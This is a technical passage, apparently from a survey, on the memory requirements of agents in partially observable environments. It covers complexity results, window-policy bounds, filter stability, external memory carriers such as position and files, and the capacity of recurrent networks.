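The theorem about finite controllers depends on using the lower limit of the average reward. Suppose an agent receives no observations and starts in a good or a bad state with equal probability. It earns 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and it can stay or switch states at each step. Whatever it does, its expected reward at each step is 1/2. A finite controller eventually repeats a fixed pattern of actions, so it also scores 1/2 under the upper limit of the average (the limsup).

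An agent with unlimited memory can score 1 under the limsup by waiting 1, 2, 16, 512, 65,536 and so on steps between switches. Each wait is much longer than all the earlier waits combined, so the running average keeps coming close to 1 after waits in the good state and close to 0 after waits in the other state. The low averages don't affect the limsup.

The gap is even larger if the agent only has to collect a reward infinitely often. In another example from the paper, the agent must load a machine before firing it, but cannot see whether it is loaded. Each step of waiting loads it with probability one half. Firing a loaded machine earns a reward and starts a new round, while firing an empty one breaks it for good. A finite controller that keeps firing has at least some fixed chance of breaking the machine in every round, so it eventually does. An agent that waits one step longer each round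 can keep the total probability of failure arbitrarily low. Its average reward goes to zero as the waits grow, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem for long-run averages.

### Small controllers can be hard to find

A task that requires little memory may still require an enormous search for a policy, while a task that requires a lot of memory may need little search. For example, the agent needs 210 memory states in the task with four cycles, but anyone who knows the cycle lengths can find the policy by multiplying them.

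Lusena and colleagues compare how hard it is to find the best policy in several settings. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of working space. For an endless run, no algorithm can solve it in general. If the number of steps and the number of memory states are both fixed, the problem is NP-hard, which is easier in theory but still has no known efficient algorithm.

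The researchers' searches succeeded more often with more memory states than an optimal policy needs. In McCallum's maze, where two states are enough, local search found an optimal policy in 34 percent of runs with two states and 63 percent with four. The researchers also ran an existing algorithm that does not limit memory in advance, and stopped it after about 40 hours without a result. The running times are not directly comparable because that algorithm was solving a somewhat different problem, with discounting and no time limit.

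Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, give a similar comparison for reaching a goal.

| Can the agent reach the goal with probability | Any policy | Fixed number of memory states |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| as close to one as desired? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| at least some given number? | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

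EXPTIME-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Limiting memory makes it easier to decide whether a policy can reach the goal with probability one, because exact probabilities no longer matter. If a memoryless policy reaches the goal with probability one, so does a policy that picks uniformly among the same actions, so it is enough to search over sets of actions.

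The second question differs from the first because policies may succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one even when no policy succeeds with probability one. Suppose an agent has only one chance to cross a bridge and cannot see whether it is ready. Each step of waiting makes the bridge ready with probability one half. No policy succeeds with probability one, but a memoryless agent that crosses with probability 0.01 at each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, and lowering the crossing probability brings its success rate closer to 100 percent.

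Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, prove that when every step has a positive cost, the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal with probability one can grow double-exponentially with the number of hidden states. An agent with exponentially many memory states may therefore need far more steps to reach the goal than it has memory states.

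Some restricted classes of environment are easier. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* gives an algorithm for environments in which an agent that once knows the state never loses track of it. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) shows that exponential memory is enough for agents that see the state but don't know which of several sets of transition rules applies, whether they need to succeed with probability one or only get arbitrarily close to it. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) shows that an algorithm can approximate the best value in a class of environments without observations where the starting state gradually stops mattering, although no algorithm can compute that value exactly in general.

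### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

An exponential lower bound means that some environments of a given size require exponential memory, but others of that size may need less. To show that a particular task needs a lot of memory, we have to find histories in it that the agent must distinguish, as in the earlier sections. This is easy in the cycle tasks because the observations never correct the agent's count, a single mistake causes failure, and the agent must succeed with certainty.

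Many benchmark tasks need much less memory. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a study of a large set of POMDPs in which memoryless policies came within 20 percent of the optimal value on 60 percent of the problems. The other 40 percent may need memory, or the method may have missed better memoryless policies.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, built controllers for drones, robots, landing craft and network traffic. The controllers must stay safe under every possible disturbance. Their tool, Verena, solved 29 of 30 problems by finding a safe controller or proving that none exists. Besides the current observation, the controllers used a median of two memory variables and a maximum of seven. These variables can hold real numbers, so two of them may store far more than two bits. The tool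 tries simple forms of memory first, and the figures leave out the problem it could not solve.

Pan and colleagues then replaced the learned memory with a window of the last one, two or three observations. On a larger set of 45 problems, windows of two or three observations solved 27, compared with 44 for the full method. In the robot, lander and network groups, windows solved seven of 24 problems. Seven is also the number of problems in those groups that have no safe controller, so the windows probably produced no working controller there, even though a few well-chosen variables were enough.

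In one of the paper's examples, very little memory can be enough even though there are infinitely many hidden states. A robot flies toward a wall with two doors, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, but does not know its own height. Early on, a beacon gives a height reading that is either 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot never learns which. It then has six moves, each changing its height by up to 1. If it treats the reading as correct and aims for a height of 1.5, it reaches the wall at a true height of either 0.5 or 2.5 and passes through a door either way.

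The controller that Verena found stores the reading as a real number and updates it after each move, but nine memory states are enough. The reading always lies between −1 and 7, and the robot can miss its target by just under half a unit without hitting the wall. It can therefore divide the range of readings into nine equal parts, remember which part contained the reading, and steer as though the reading were at the middle of that part. It needs no other memory because it always sees its horizontal position.

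## Conditions under which a short record is enough

The worst-case environments require so much memory because old information stays relevant and can't be observed again. Many tasks require less. Discounting can make late mistakes matter little. The hidden state can change until old facts about it are out of date, or new observations can reveal it again. Sometimes the same action is right whatever the old facts were.

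### How much discounting saves

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from step t onward is worth at most γ^t/(1 − γ), or a fraction γ^t of the largest possible total. A policy with an N-step window has the full history during the first N steps, so it can copy the optimal policy until then. In any environment, such a policy loses at most γ^N/(1 − γ), however badly it acts afterward.

A window of 44 steps is enough to keep the loss below 1 percent of the largest total at γ = 0.9, 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. No general bound can be much lower, because if the correct turn in the corridor gave a reward of 1 at every step from then on, an agent that had forgotten the sign would lose half of the remaining reward.

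A loss that is tiny when discounted back to the first step can be large when it occurs, as with regret in a long corridor. An agent that has run for 5,000 steps may lose half its remaining reward by forgetting something it saw 1,000 steps ago.

### Actions that suit many beliefs

Suppose treating a patient carries a loss of 1 and leaving the disease untreated carries a loss of 100. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1 percent. If the patient's current complaints keep that probability at 5 percent or more whatever earlier tests found, the physician can forget the tests. Even if they raised the probability from 5 to 95 percent, the best action would stay the same. RECAP also uses the fact that beliefs can differ without changing the best action when it chooses which beliefs to merge.

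Most guarantees for window policies don't account for this saving. They bound the distance between two beliefs and assume that any difference could lead to a serious mistake.

### When two observers come to agree

A filter is the rule that updates a belief after each action and observation. It is stable if two observers who start with different priors and then see the same actions and observations end up with nearly the same belief. Stability matters for window policies because they replace the belief at the start of the window with a fixed guess, which is like starting from the wrong prior.

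In the earlier example, the rewarded side switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and the sensor is right with probability 0.8. One observer initially assigns probability 0.9 to "left", and the other assigns it 0.1.

| Reading | First observer | Second observer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Left | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Left | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Right | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
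| Left | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Left | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The difference between the two observers' beliefs grows at the third reading because a surprising observation can push two probabilities apart. The gap between their log odds, however, never grows. Each reading multiplies both observers' odds by 4 or by 1/4, which leaves this gap unchanged, and the possible switch before each reading shrinks it by at least 20 percent. The beliefs therefore converge at a geometric rate for every sequence of readings.

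Either the switching or the sensor readings can be enough alone to bring the two observers' beliefs together. The switching would still move both observers' beliefs toward one half if the sensor were useless. If the side never switched, the readings would eventually make both observers nearly certain of the truth.

### Kara and Yüksel's bound for windows

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, bound the loss of the best policy with an N-step window by

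loss ≤ K · α^N · γ^N, where α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O).

The terms are as follows.

- γ is the discount factor, and γ^N appears for the reason given above: the policy has the full history for the first N steps.
- δ_T measures how strongly the transitions mix. For two states and one action, add up the smaller of the two probabilities of each next state. δ_T is the lowest such sum over all pairs of states and all actions.
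- δ_O is the same overlap for observation probabilities. It equals 1 when observations carry no information and 0 when some pair of states never produces the same observation.
- K depends on the discount factor, the largest cost, and how sharply costs and transition probabilities vary with the state. It does not depend on N.

The theorem assumes a known model with finitely many actions and observations, and α must be below 1. The fixed guess at the start of the window must not rule out any state the agent could be in. The discount factor γ must also be below 1/(4c + 1), where c bounds how much a change in the current belief can alter the distribution of the next one. The paper's general estimate of c is never below 1, so with that estimate the theorem covers only discount factors below 0.2. At those values, discounting alone brings the loss under 1 percent within three steps.

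In the two-state example, δ_T is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and δ_O is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. This gives α = 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, so the theorem does not apply, even though the beliefs converge. If the side switched with probability 0.3, α would be 0.64. A perfect sensor would then raise α to 0.8, although an agent with a perfect sensor needs no memory. In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, halving the transition noise raises the sensor noise that the condition requires from 1.65 to 20 times the size of the signal.

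A later paper removes the restriction on discounting. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, prove that once the window is full,

loss ≤ 2C/(1 − γ) · Σ γ^t L_t,

where C is the largest cost in a single step. L_t is the expected distance between the true belief and the belief computed from a window that starts at step t, under the worst policy. Any argument that bounds L_t will do. In the two-state example, with even odds as the fixed guess, the odds argument gives L_t ≤ 1.1 × 0.8^N. The table shows the window length that guarantees a loss below 1 percent of the largest total.

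| Discount factor | Steps, from discounting alone | Steps, from forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 56 |

Making the agent ten times more patient multiplies the first figure by about ten but adds only about ten steps to the second. The same paper shows that an agent can learn such a window policy without a model using a form of Q-learning that converges in the long run.

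Several recent papers start from a stricter form of stability. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) assumes that every action and observation brings any two beliefs closer by a fixed factor, and shows that the value error then falls exponentially with the length of the history kept. The third reading in the example violates this assumption. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses filter stability for games with several players, and notes that this stability requires transitions that mix enough and observations that are noisy enough. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) adds constraints on the policy, and finds that errors in both the reward and the set of allowed policies shrink geometrically with window length. These results give upper limits on storage,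 since a window of N steps with O possible observations and A possible actions takes about N log₂(OA) bits.

### Observations that are informative at every step

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, object that mixing conditions must hold for every action, and that a requirement for noisy observations is the opposite of what one would expect. They place no condition on the transitions. Instead, they require that different beliefs predict different observations. If b and b′ are two beliefs over the hidden state, and Ob and Ob′ are the observation probabilities they imply, then

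‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ κ ‖b − b′‖

must hold for every pair of beliefs, where ‖·‖ adds up absolute differences. An environment with κ > 0 is called observable. The sensor that is right with probability 0.8 has κ = 0.6. One that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 0.5. A designer can often add better sensors but can rarely change how the world moves, which is the paper's case for putting the assumption on the observations.

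The proof follows the expected divergence between the true belief and one that started from a uniform guess. A single observation can increase it, as in the table above. On average, though, it falls by the divergence between the observations that the two beliefs predict, and observability keeps those predictions apart for as long as the beliefs differ. A more careful version of this argument shows that the expected distance shrinks exponentially. For S states, an episode of H steps and a total loss of at most ε, a window of order

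log(SH/ε)/κ⁴

is enough. Halving ε adds a fixed number of steps, while halving κ multiplies the length by 16.

To find the policy, the planner treats all states as equally likely at the start of each window, computes the resulting belief, and runs dynamic programming over all possible windows. This takes time of order H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/κ⁴) for some constant C, which is quasipolynomial because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem size.

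The theorem's constants are too large for practical use. The proof guarantees that a measure of distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − κ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, so at κ = 0.6 the guaranteed window is trillions of steps long. The theorem describes how the window grows, but for a particular task, a direct calculation like the one with odds is far better.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound on planning time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that no algorithm solves the logical problem 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)). Under this conjecture, the exponent in the planning time must grow at least in proportion to log(SAHO/ε)/κ, so no polynomial-time planner exists even for constant κ. The upper and lower bounds still differ in their dependence on κ. The lower bound applies to computation, not memory. In the hard instances that have a perfect policy, that policy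 follows a fixed schedule of actions, so it needs to track only the current time step.

A short record may not be enough even if the observations distinguish every pair of states. Imagine two lamps, each on or off, and a sensor that shows one of them at random at each step. Any two of the four states give different observation probabilities. Suppose the lamps change at random at every step, but matching lamps stay matched and differing lamps stay different. The readings never reveal whether the lamps match, so an agent that learned this at the start has to remember it. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can take exponential time if the only guarantee is that the observations distinguish every pair of states.

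### A cue that never returns

The corridor fails all of these conditions, which leaves only the discounting bound. The sign never changes, so δ_T is zero and α is at least 1. The walls look the same whatever the sign was, so κ is zero. Two observers who disagree about the sign at the entrance disagree just as much at the junction. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) calls guarantees for finite windows seemingly hopeless without forgetting, since the important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past.

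A small change to the task makes a window useful again. If each stretch of wall repeated the sign with probability 0.05, a policy with a 90-step window would have to guess only when it saw no repetition, which would happen about 1 percent of the time. On average, it would lose about 0.005 of the reward in a corridor of any length.

Even in the original corridor, the failure is specific to windows. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) combines a window with a summary of the older past. It calls an environment ρ-decodable if some rule, using only the current observation, guesses the hidden state correctly with probability at least ρ in every state. Each guess then counts as a revelation of the true state with probability ρ/2, although the agent never learns which guesses were revelations. The agent keeps a record of the last L steps and, for each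 of those steps, the probability that the latest revelation happened then. If the agent knew when that revelation happened, the record would determine its belief, so these probabilities are all it needs from before the record. It can update them at each step without the older history.

A record of L = (2/ρ) ln(4H²/ε) steps is enough, and the planning time is again quasipolynomial. Every environment with S states is at least 1/S-decodable, because the decoding rule can guess the state at random. If the agent has a clock, only the sign is hidden in the corridor, so ρ is one half. For 100 steps and an error of 0.1, the record covers 52 steps. The sign drops out of the record about halfway along the corridor, but the weights preserve it. The general construction sets aside more than 1,000 bits for this task, which needs only one.

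Decodability also covers environments in which differences between observers' beliefs fade very slowly. In one of the paper's examples, the state stays permanently in one of two groups, and the only evidence about which group resembles tosses of a coin whose bias shrinks as 1/√S. Two observers then need on the order of S log(1/ε) steps to agree, but ρ does not shrink as S grows.

Dobson and colleagues bound storage as well as computation. If all the sizes in the problem are at most M, and ρ and the allowed error are fixed, their controller needs on the order of (log M)² bits. Golowich and colleagues' planner needs a similar amount when κ is fixed. Whether any controller can work with fewer bits is an open question.

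### Summaries that beat a window of the same size

A counter made fewer errors than a window of the same size when a coin's bias was fixed, and it can also do so when the hidden state changes. Suppose the rewarded side switches with probability 0.01, the sensor is still right 80 percent of the time, and the agent has two bits of memory. If the agent stores its last two readings and takes a majority vote with the current one, it names the wrong side 11.2 percent of the time. If it uses the two bits as a four-level counter that moves up after "left" and down after "right", it is wrong 7.3 percent of the time. The counter's value still depends partly on readings that a window would have dropped.

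A memory trace applies the same idea to real numbers. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, replace the window with a running average,

z_t = λ z_(t−1) + (1 − λ) y_t,

where y_t is a vector with a 1 in the position of the current observation and 0 elsewhere. The trace has only as many entries as there are observations. A larger λ gives more weight to the past.

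Eberhard and colleagues prove that for any rational λ between 0 and 1, different finite histories always have different traces, so a trace with unlimited precision holds the entire history. But two histories that agree on the last m observations have traces at most √2 λ^m apart, so a learner that can fit only smooth functions cannot easily separate them.

The paper bounds the number of samples an agent needs to estimate the value of a fixed policy from recorded data. The bound depends on the size of the set of functions the learner has to choose from. For λ below one half, this size is the same for traces and windows up to constant factors. For larger λ, traces can do much better. In a corridor of length k with four kinds of observation, the measure grows as 4^k for windows but at most as k³ for traces with λ = (k − 1)/k. At k = 100 with this λ, the two possible signs produce final traces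 that differ by about 0.004, which is small but enough for a smooth function to tell them apart. With λ = 0.5, the difference would be below 10^-30.

Eberhard and colleagues tested two agents in the corridor. One had a window as long as the corridor, and the other had the current observation plus a single trace. The agent with the trace learned better when the corridor was long. The window contained everything the agent needed, but it made the network's input too large to learn from easily.

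### Random choices in place of memory

An agent that sees the full state can act optimally without memory (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *The act of remembering*). Under partial observation, random choices can help a memoryless agent, as in Sinha and Mahajan's three-state problem, but how much they help depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized.

A machine has two buttons, A and B, and only one is live at a time. Pressing the live button gives a reward of 1 and makes the other button live. Pressing the dead button does nothing. The machine always looks the same, and A is live at the start. A deterministic memoryless agent presses the same button forever, so it receives a total reward of at most 1. An agent that picks a button at random has a 50% chance of pressing the live one at each step, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 its expected total reward is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) =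 5. An agent with one bit of memory can alternate between the buttons, starting with A, and receive 10.

Randomness helps here because a wrong press wastes only one step. If pressing the dead button broke the machine for good, the deterministic agent would still earn 1 and the agent with one bit would still earn 10, but the best random policy, which presses A about 78 percent of the time, would earn only 1.09.

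## Memory held outside the agent

Lower bounds on memory seem to imply that if a task needs k bits from the past, an agent that succeeds at it stores k bits internally. In the corridor, any agent that reliably turns the correct way would have to hold the sign in its own memory.

The inference assumes that only internal memory can carry information from the past to the present. Suppose the corridor is wide enough to walk along either wall, and the agent can see which wall is beside it. A memoryless policy can then earn the full reward. The agent steps to the wall on the side the sign indicates, walks straight ahead, and at the junction turns toward the wall beside it. The agent's position carries the one bit of information from the entrance to the junction.

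This is consistent with the lower bounds. In the counting argument, two histories conflict only if the same observations can follow both, and here the two signs lead to different observations. The wide corridor is a different task, and it requires no internal memory. It is a mistake to apply a memory requirement computed for one description of a task to a setting where the observations carry more information.

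### Routes from the past to the present

Posture can store information, as position can. A robot arm that can sense its own pose may lean slightly toward the slot it will need later.

An agent that controls the timing of its actions can encode information in that timing and recover it later from a clock. Suppose the corridor agent may wait at the entrance and its rules may depend on the time. If it leaves at once after "left" and one step later after "right", it reaches the junction at step n + 1 or n + 2, respectively. It can then choose its turn by the clock, without any internal memory.

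A language-model agent can write "left" in a file and open the file at the junction. Text that stays in its context has the same effect without the extra step. Whether such notes belong to the agent is a matter of where one draws the boundary. The lower bound applies to the agent and its notes together, and it does not determine how they divide the bits. (The next section covers written reasoning and key-value caches.)

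A component that looks memoryless may also retain information from earlier steps. If a camera's software averages recent frames, the image it produces at the junction still contains a faint trace of the sign.

An agent can also store memory as marks in its environment. The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism with no brain, leaves a trail of slime as it moves. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether it uses this trail to find its way. They placed sugar behind a U-shaped barrier, so that heading straight for the sugar led into a dead end. On clean agar, 96 percent of 24 slime molds reached the sugar within 120 hours. On agar coated with slime, which masked their own trails, only 33 percent of 24 did. The slime molds on coated agar also spent almost ten times as long on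 ground they had already explored.

The coating might have caused trouble in some other way, perhaps by making the sugar harder to sense. Reid and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the barrier. The slime molds did about equally well on both surfaces, with one failure in each group, so the coating mattered only when there was a trap to escape. The trail may not be the organism's only record of the past. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes how tubes in the slime mold's body thicken near a food source, and this thickening may store the direction of the food.

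### What an artifact saves

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such marks. An observation o is an *artifact* of a different observation o′ if the agent can see o only after seeing o′. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page before closing a book, so a folded page implies that the reader saw the page unfolded earlier.

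Their main theorem concerns a history H that contains an artifact and the earlier observation it implies. Removing the earlier observation gives a shorter history H′ that is just as informative about what comes next:

I(O_(t+1); H) = I(O_(t+1); H′),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The two sides could differ only by what the removed observation adds to H′. It adds nothing, because H′ contains the artifact, which already determines it. The proof needs the artifact to fix when the earlier observation occurred, not only that it occurred.

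The theorem does not quantify how much memory an artifact saves. In the original corridor, the agent sees "junction" only after seeing "corridor" one step earlier, so "junction" is an artifact of "corridor". The agent can drop the earlier observation without losing information, but it still needs one bit to remember the sign. In the wide corridor, being at the left wall at the junction implies that the agent saw "left", but only if its policy uses the walls to record the sign. The existence of a useful artifact can therefore depend on how the agent acts.

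Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalizes memory if agents of the same design, with no more capacity, do worse once the artifacts become unreliable. In their experiments, they looked for small agents that did at least as well with a visible artifact as larger agents did without one. The agents had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, where each cell had its own faint pattern of dots. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start.

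The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs for agents that estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels in view. The columns give the number of weights per action.

| Visible artifact | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Slightly longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
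| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent that had 16 weights and could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much as one that had 64 weights and saw no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the smaller agent externalized up to 48 weights per action.

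All these agents act on the current observation alone. Their weights are not memory states, so they have zero bits of memory at every size. An agent with the full view can recognize each cell by its pattern, so once it has learned the route, it needs no memory within an episode, whether or not there is a path.

The number of weights also determines how much the agent sees, because each weight corresponds to one pixel. An agent with 16 weights sees only 4 × 4 pixels. Since a tenth of the pixels are black, nearly a fifth of the cells would look blank to it. A path may therefore help the agent tell places apart and also make a good rule easier to learn. Deep networks, which had the full view at every size, also did better with the shortest path, though often only slightly. A network with three layers of 16 units earned 4,313 with the path and 3,658 without it.

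Martin and colleagues drew most of the paths themselves, so these worked more like a map than a memory. Only the fading trail recorded the agent's own movements. Agents with 256 weights and the trail earned more than agents with 400 weights and no path, but so did agents with 256 weights and no path. The extra weights therefore gave no advantage that the trail could have replaced. Among agents with 256 weights, the trail raised the average reward from 6,842 to 7,599, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. The experiments are good evidence that a helpful path reduces the number of parameters needed to learn a route, but weak evidence that an agent's own trail does. They do not measure how many memory states a path can replace.

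### When a measurement misses a carrier

An incomplete measurement can also make internal memory look smaller than it is. In the two-cue task, where a robot arm must remember both a grasp side and a slot, Li and colleagues tested a policy with an ordinary recurrent network. They measured a discrete code computed from the network's hidden state and found 1.06 bits during the first wait, when the task requires two. The hidden state carried the rest of the information, passing from step to step without going through the code. In their corridor task, the same setup gave 1.52 bits where two were necessary.

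Their main agents have a *sole-carrier* design to prevent this, in which the code is the only thing inside the policy that persists between steps. The policy computes each new code from the previous code, the last action and the current observation, and chooses its action from the code and the current observation.

The arm's pose can still carry information about the slot. In one run, the gap between the average hand positions for the two slots grew from 0.04 to 2.07 cm while the arm moved the object. This gap is easy to overlook because the arm's ordinary error was also about 2 cm. In a policy that worked from camera images, the positions differed by 5.7 cm, but the policy did not use this information and chose the slot no better than chance.

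To block this route, Li and colleagues built a version in which the part that chose the side and slot received only the code and a coarse summary of the observation. A separate memoryless controller moved the arm. When training included predictions of the later grasp and placement, all 32 runs passed the memory test. They carried 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 afterwards.

An object's position can also carry information. In the task where the arm weighs an object by lifting it, the loaded arm set the object down between 1 and 11 mm too far forward. A classifier could identify the mass class from observations during the wait with 88.5 percent accuracy, where chance was 25 percent. After the researchers changed the task to return the object to a fixed position, accuracy fell to chance.

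A mismatch between behavior and measured memory can reveal such leaks. In an early dataset, policies chose the correct slot even though their codes held no information about it. A timing error had caused this by recording each camera image one step late. To test how reliably a mismatch reveals a leak, Li and colleagues added one deliberately. During the second wait, they shifted the object's reported height up or down depending on the slot, and they trained 16 policies for each size of shift.

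| Shift (mm) | Task success | Policies choosing the right slot | Of these, failing the memory test for the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 83% | 15 | 11 |
| 4 | 84% | 14 | 8 |
| 8 | 96% | 16 | 4 |

Larger leaks improved performance, so a high success rate did not reveal the problem. The researchers had planned to look for correct policies whose codes carried less than 0.9 bits, but this rule caught only one of the 96 runs, because codes can hold other information. The last column uses a rule they devised afterwards. It flagged none of the 166 correct policies trained without a leak or extra training signals, but it missed most of the policies with the largest shift. When the leak is that large, the code can copy it from the observations during the wait, which makes the memory look sufficient. A more direct check is to train a classifier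 to predict the slot from the raw observations alone.

### Estimating memory from behavior

Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, proposed a method that needs no access to the agent's internals. It estimates how much the past helps to predict an action once the current observation is known. If the agent has K memory states, then

I(action; past | current observation) ≤ log₂ K.

Given the current observation, the past can affect the agent's action only through the memory state. The agent's update rule may depend on the time, so a clock does not count as memory.

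Positions and marks visible in the current observation do not count either. The estimate is zero for the agent that follows a wall in the wide corridor, and one bit at the junction for an agent in the original corridor. Averaging over all 102 steps of a corridor with n = 100 would reduce the one-bit estimate to about 0.01 bits, but Dann and colleagues prove that the bound also holds for selected situations alone, such as arrivals at the junction.

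The estimate can be far below the true requirement because it counts only information that affects the current action. In the two-cue task, the estimate is zero during the first wait, even though memory must hold two bits then. An agent that must be able to report any one of n stored bits needs n bits of memory, but its one-bit answer reveals at most one bit. The method also counts past information as memory if it reaches the action by any route missing from the recorded observations, so it cannot distinguish a recurrent network from a camera that averages frames.

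Dann and colleagues applied the method to agents trained on 49 Atari games. Each agent saw the last four frames, which gave it a perfect but short record of the game. They recorded 10,000 games per agent and estimated how much each earlier frame added. Small samples can make unrelated quantities look related, so they compared each result with 100 estimates based on randomly redrawn actions. The use of earlier frames differed sharply between games, although every agent saw the same number of frames.

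### Locating a required bit

These methods suggest a procedure for finding out where an agent holds a bit that it needs:

1. Specify the bit, when the agent receives it and when it must use it.
2. List everything that persists in between, including recurrent activity, filters, pose, position, objects, files, context text and the timing of actions.
3. Train a classifier to predict the bit from each carrier.
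4. Block each carrier, by clearing it or replacing its contents with those from a random other run, and measure success again.
5. Block the carriers in combination.
6. Apply the same blocks to a version of the task that does not need the bit, to check for side effects.

The table shows the expected success rates in the wide corridor when, just before the junction, the experimenter resets the agent's memory, moves the agent to the middle, or does both. If one carrier of the information (memory or position) is blocked, the agent uses whatever the other still provides. A block has to last until the decision, because otherwise the agent may restore the lost information from another carrier.

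| Where the agent holds the sign | Memory reset | Moved to the middle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Position only | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A copy in each | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Split between them | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If an agent keeps a copy of the same bit in each of two carriers, blocking either one alone has no effect, so tests also need to block both together. An agent could instead split the bit by picking a wall at random and remembering only whether it matches the sign. Neither the wall nor the memory would then reveal anything about the sign by itself, so a classifier would also have to examine them together.

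If the agent still succeeds some of the time after a route is blocked, its success rate gives a lower bound on the information the other carriers provide. For example, if it turns correctly 75 percent of the time, they must provide at least 1 − h(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits about the sign, where h is the binary entropy function. If success stays at 100 percent with every external route blocked, the agent must hold the whole bit internally.

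A drop in success is harder to interpret, because an agent can fail for reasons other than lost memory. In the weighing task, some of Li and colleagues' policies passed the memory test on recordings of the expert but chose the correct grasp side only 30 percent of the time when acting alone. The researchers then had the scripted expert do the weighing while the policies watched and updated their memory. With a six-step wait, the policies chose the correct side 99 percent of the time. They could store and use the weight, but their own lifting was too imprecise to give a clear reading of it.

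## How much recurrent networks and transformers can carry forward

Neural networks carry information forward in two main ways. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state of fixed size and updates it at every step. A transformer keeps a record of all its earlier inputs and reads from it when processing the next one. To apply the earlier bounds to either design, we need to know how many memory states it has.

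### Counting the states of a recurrent network

A hidden state of n numbers at p bits each holds at most np bits. Many recent recurrent layers store a matrix instead of a short vector. In linear attention, for example, each input produces a key vector k and a value vector v, both of length d, and the layer adds the product vkᵀ to the stored matrix. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that one such unit, called a head, is equivalent to a recurrent network whose hidden state has d² + d numbers. With d = 128 and 16 bits per number, that is about 264,000 bits.

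*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 7 billion parameters in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent. Each recurrent layer has 30 heads, and each head stores a 192 × 96 matrix, so at 16 bits per number the layer holds 8.8 million bits. A text of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most 544,000 bits, so by bit count alone, one layer could hold it 16 times over.

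A layer can use only a fraction of this capacity, partly because of how it reads its memory. A head looks something up by multiplying its matrix by a query vector. The matrix has 96 columns, so every query is a linear combination of 96 independent queries, and the results for those 96 determine the result for any other. Each head can therefore look up at most 96 unrelated items exactly.

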